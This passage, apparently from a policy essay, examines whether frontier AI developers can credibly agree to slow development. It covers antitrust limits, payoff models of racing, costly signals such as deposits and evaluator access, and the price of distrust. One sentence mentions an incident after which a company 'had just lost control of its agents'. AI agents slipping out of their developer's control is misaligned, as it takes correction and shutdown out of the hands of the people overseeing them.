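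Concerns about antitrust law predated the suit. In June, Anthropic's research institute raised the possibility of a coordinated, verified pause, and Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warned that antitrust law might prevent it. Holland & Knight's lawyers think agreements to slow development raise significant issues because a court could see them as deals between competitors to restrict output. Existing protections, such as a law on joint research ventures, only partly cover such agreements.

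Lawmakers, regulators and some smaller firms fear that an antitrust exemption would strengthen the largest companies, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller takes a middle position in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, arguing that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests.

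A narrower bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. This could help them agree on how dangerous racing is. But as Asianet Newsable describes it, the bill covers sharing information, not limiting pace, so it would probably not protect a promise to slow down. Europe offers even less help, since the European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, Constantin notes.

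David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI until March, said that if Anthropic's and OpenAI's unreleased models are dangerous, the two should slow down without seeking special treatment. They can do this lawfully if each decides alone. But in the two-developer game, a company that slows alone gets a payoff of 0 if its rival keeps racing, and the lawsuit challenges a deal between them to avoid that result. A law that set the pace for every company would remove the need for a private agreement and, in the game, would also supply the penalty.

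### Signals that cost something

Without such a law, a developer can make its promise more believable by accepting a loss to send a signal. In the game with a payoff of 3, a sincere developer gains 2 if its rival believes it, because both slow and it gets 4 instead of 2. A developer that has already decided to race gains only 1 from being believed, because it gets 3 instead of 2. A signal that lowers the sender's payoff by 1.5 is therefore worth sending only for the sincere developer. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov find the same limits in their model, where insincere senders copy a signal if the loss is too small and nobody sends it if the loss is too large.

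If the payoff from racing against a slower rival is 5, the insincere developer gains 3 from being believed, while the sincere one still gains only 2. The insincere developer would therefore accept any expense that the sincere one would. To distinguish the two, the signal has to cost more for a developer that breaks its word. For example, each developer could put down a deposit that it forfeits if evaluators catch it racing.

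Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied the idea of costly signals to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published in 2023. They described four kinds of cost, which governments and companies can both use:

- **Tied hands:** a public commitment that would be embarrassing or politically expensive to break.
- **Sunk costs:** money or opportunities that the sender gives up at the start.
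- **Instalment costs:** expenses that the sender must keep paying.
- **Reducible costs:** expenses at the start that the sender can recover later, depending on what it does.

"Decoding Intentions," a 2023 paper co-written by Helen Toner, used Anthropic and OpenAI as its examples from business. Anthropic had held back its chatbot Claude until another company had a comparable product on the market, which meant giving up a possible lead. OpenAI had published a system card, a long account of the risks of its GPT-4 model, but the paper argued that the earlier launch of ChatGPT had drowned out that signal by setting off a rush among competitors. Toner sat on OpenAI's board, and Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, objected to the paper shortly before the board dismissed him in November 2023. He returned within days, and she left the board.

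Both signals now carry less information. SB 53 makes such reports compulsory for large developers, so publishing one no longer distinguishes a careful company from one that is only obeying the law. Anthropic's delay was a real sacrifice when the company was young, but by September 2026 it was winning the race, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). Its sacrifice in 2022 is weak evidence of what it will give up as it prepares to sell shares to the public.

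In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) relies on Anthropic's record, saying that the company has many times given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes is forced to act by circumstances. Forced actions should count for little in a developer's record. For example, OpenAI paused some training after the Hugging Face incident, but a company that had just lost control of its agents would probably have done so to protect itself.

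Karpf points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share offering. A delay would have been an expensive and very visible signal, though it might not have slowed any research. Giving evaluators access is a better-targeted signal, because a sincere developer gives up some secrecy and convenience, while one that is secretly racing also risks exposure. The signal weakens as the developer narrows that access, and Mowshowitz says that Anthropic and OpenAI have not fully kept their promise to give evaluators employee-like access.

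### What it costs to disbelieve a sincere promise

Disbelieving sincere promises lowers the developers' combined payoff more than believing a false one. If a developer believes a false promise and slows, it gets 0 instead of 2 and its rival gets 3 instead of 2, so their total falls from 4 to 3. If two sincere developers disbelieve each other and race, their total is 4 when it could have been 8.

A developer that counts both companies' payoffs should slow down if there is at least a one-in-six chance that its rival will. If it counts only its own payoff, it should slow down only when that chance is at least two in three. Between those figures, each developer serves its own interest by discounting the other's promise, but their combined payoff is lower as a result. A government can solve this problem by offering to check both companies, so that neither has to take the other's promise on trust.

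Those totals count only the two developers. If a slowdown takes more than 4 from customers, who get worse products or pay more, it lowers the overall total even though both developers gain. The lawsuit is about this loss, and Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes the alleged harm as falling on paid subscribers. The totals also leave out the people a dangerous system would hurt, who gain from a slowdown. If the harm could be as large as Amodei fears, their interest could easily outweigh the subscribers'.

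A broken promise can also make later ones harder to believe. In one version of Gyarmathy and Lukyanov's model, attempts at reassurance sometimes become public, and a public success can lead to permanent peace between the two sides, while a public failure can lead to permanent distrust. Developers that promise a vague slowdown and then appear to break that promise could therefore end up worse off than if they had said nothing. They would do better to start with a limit they are sure they can keep and an evaluator can check.
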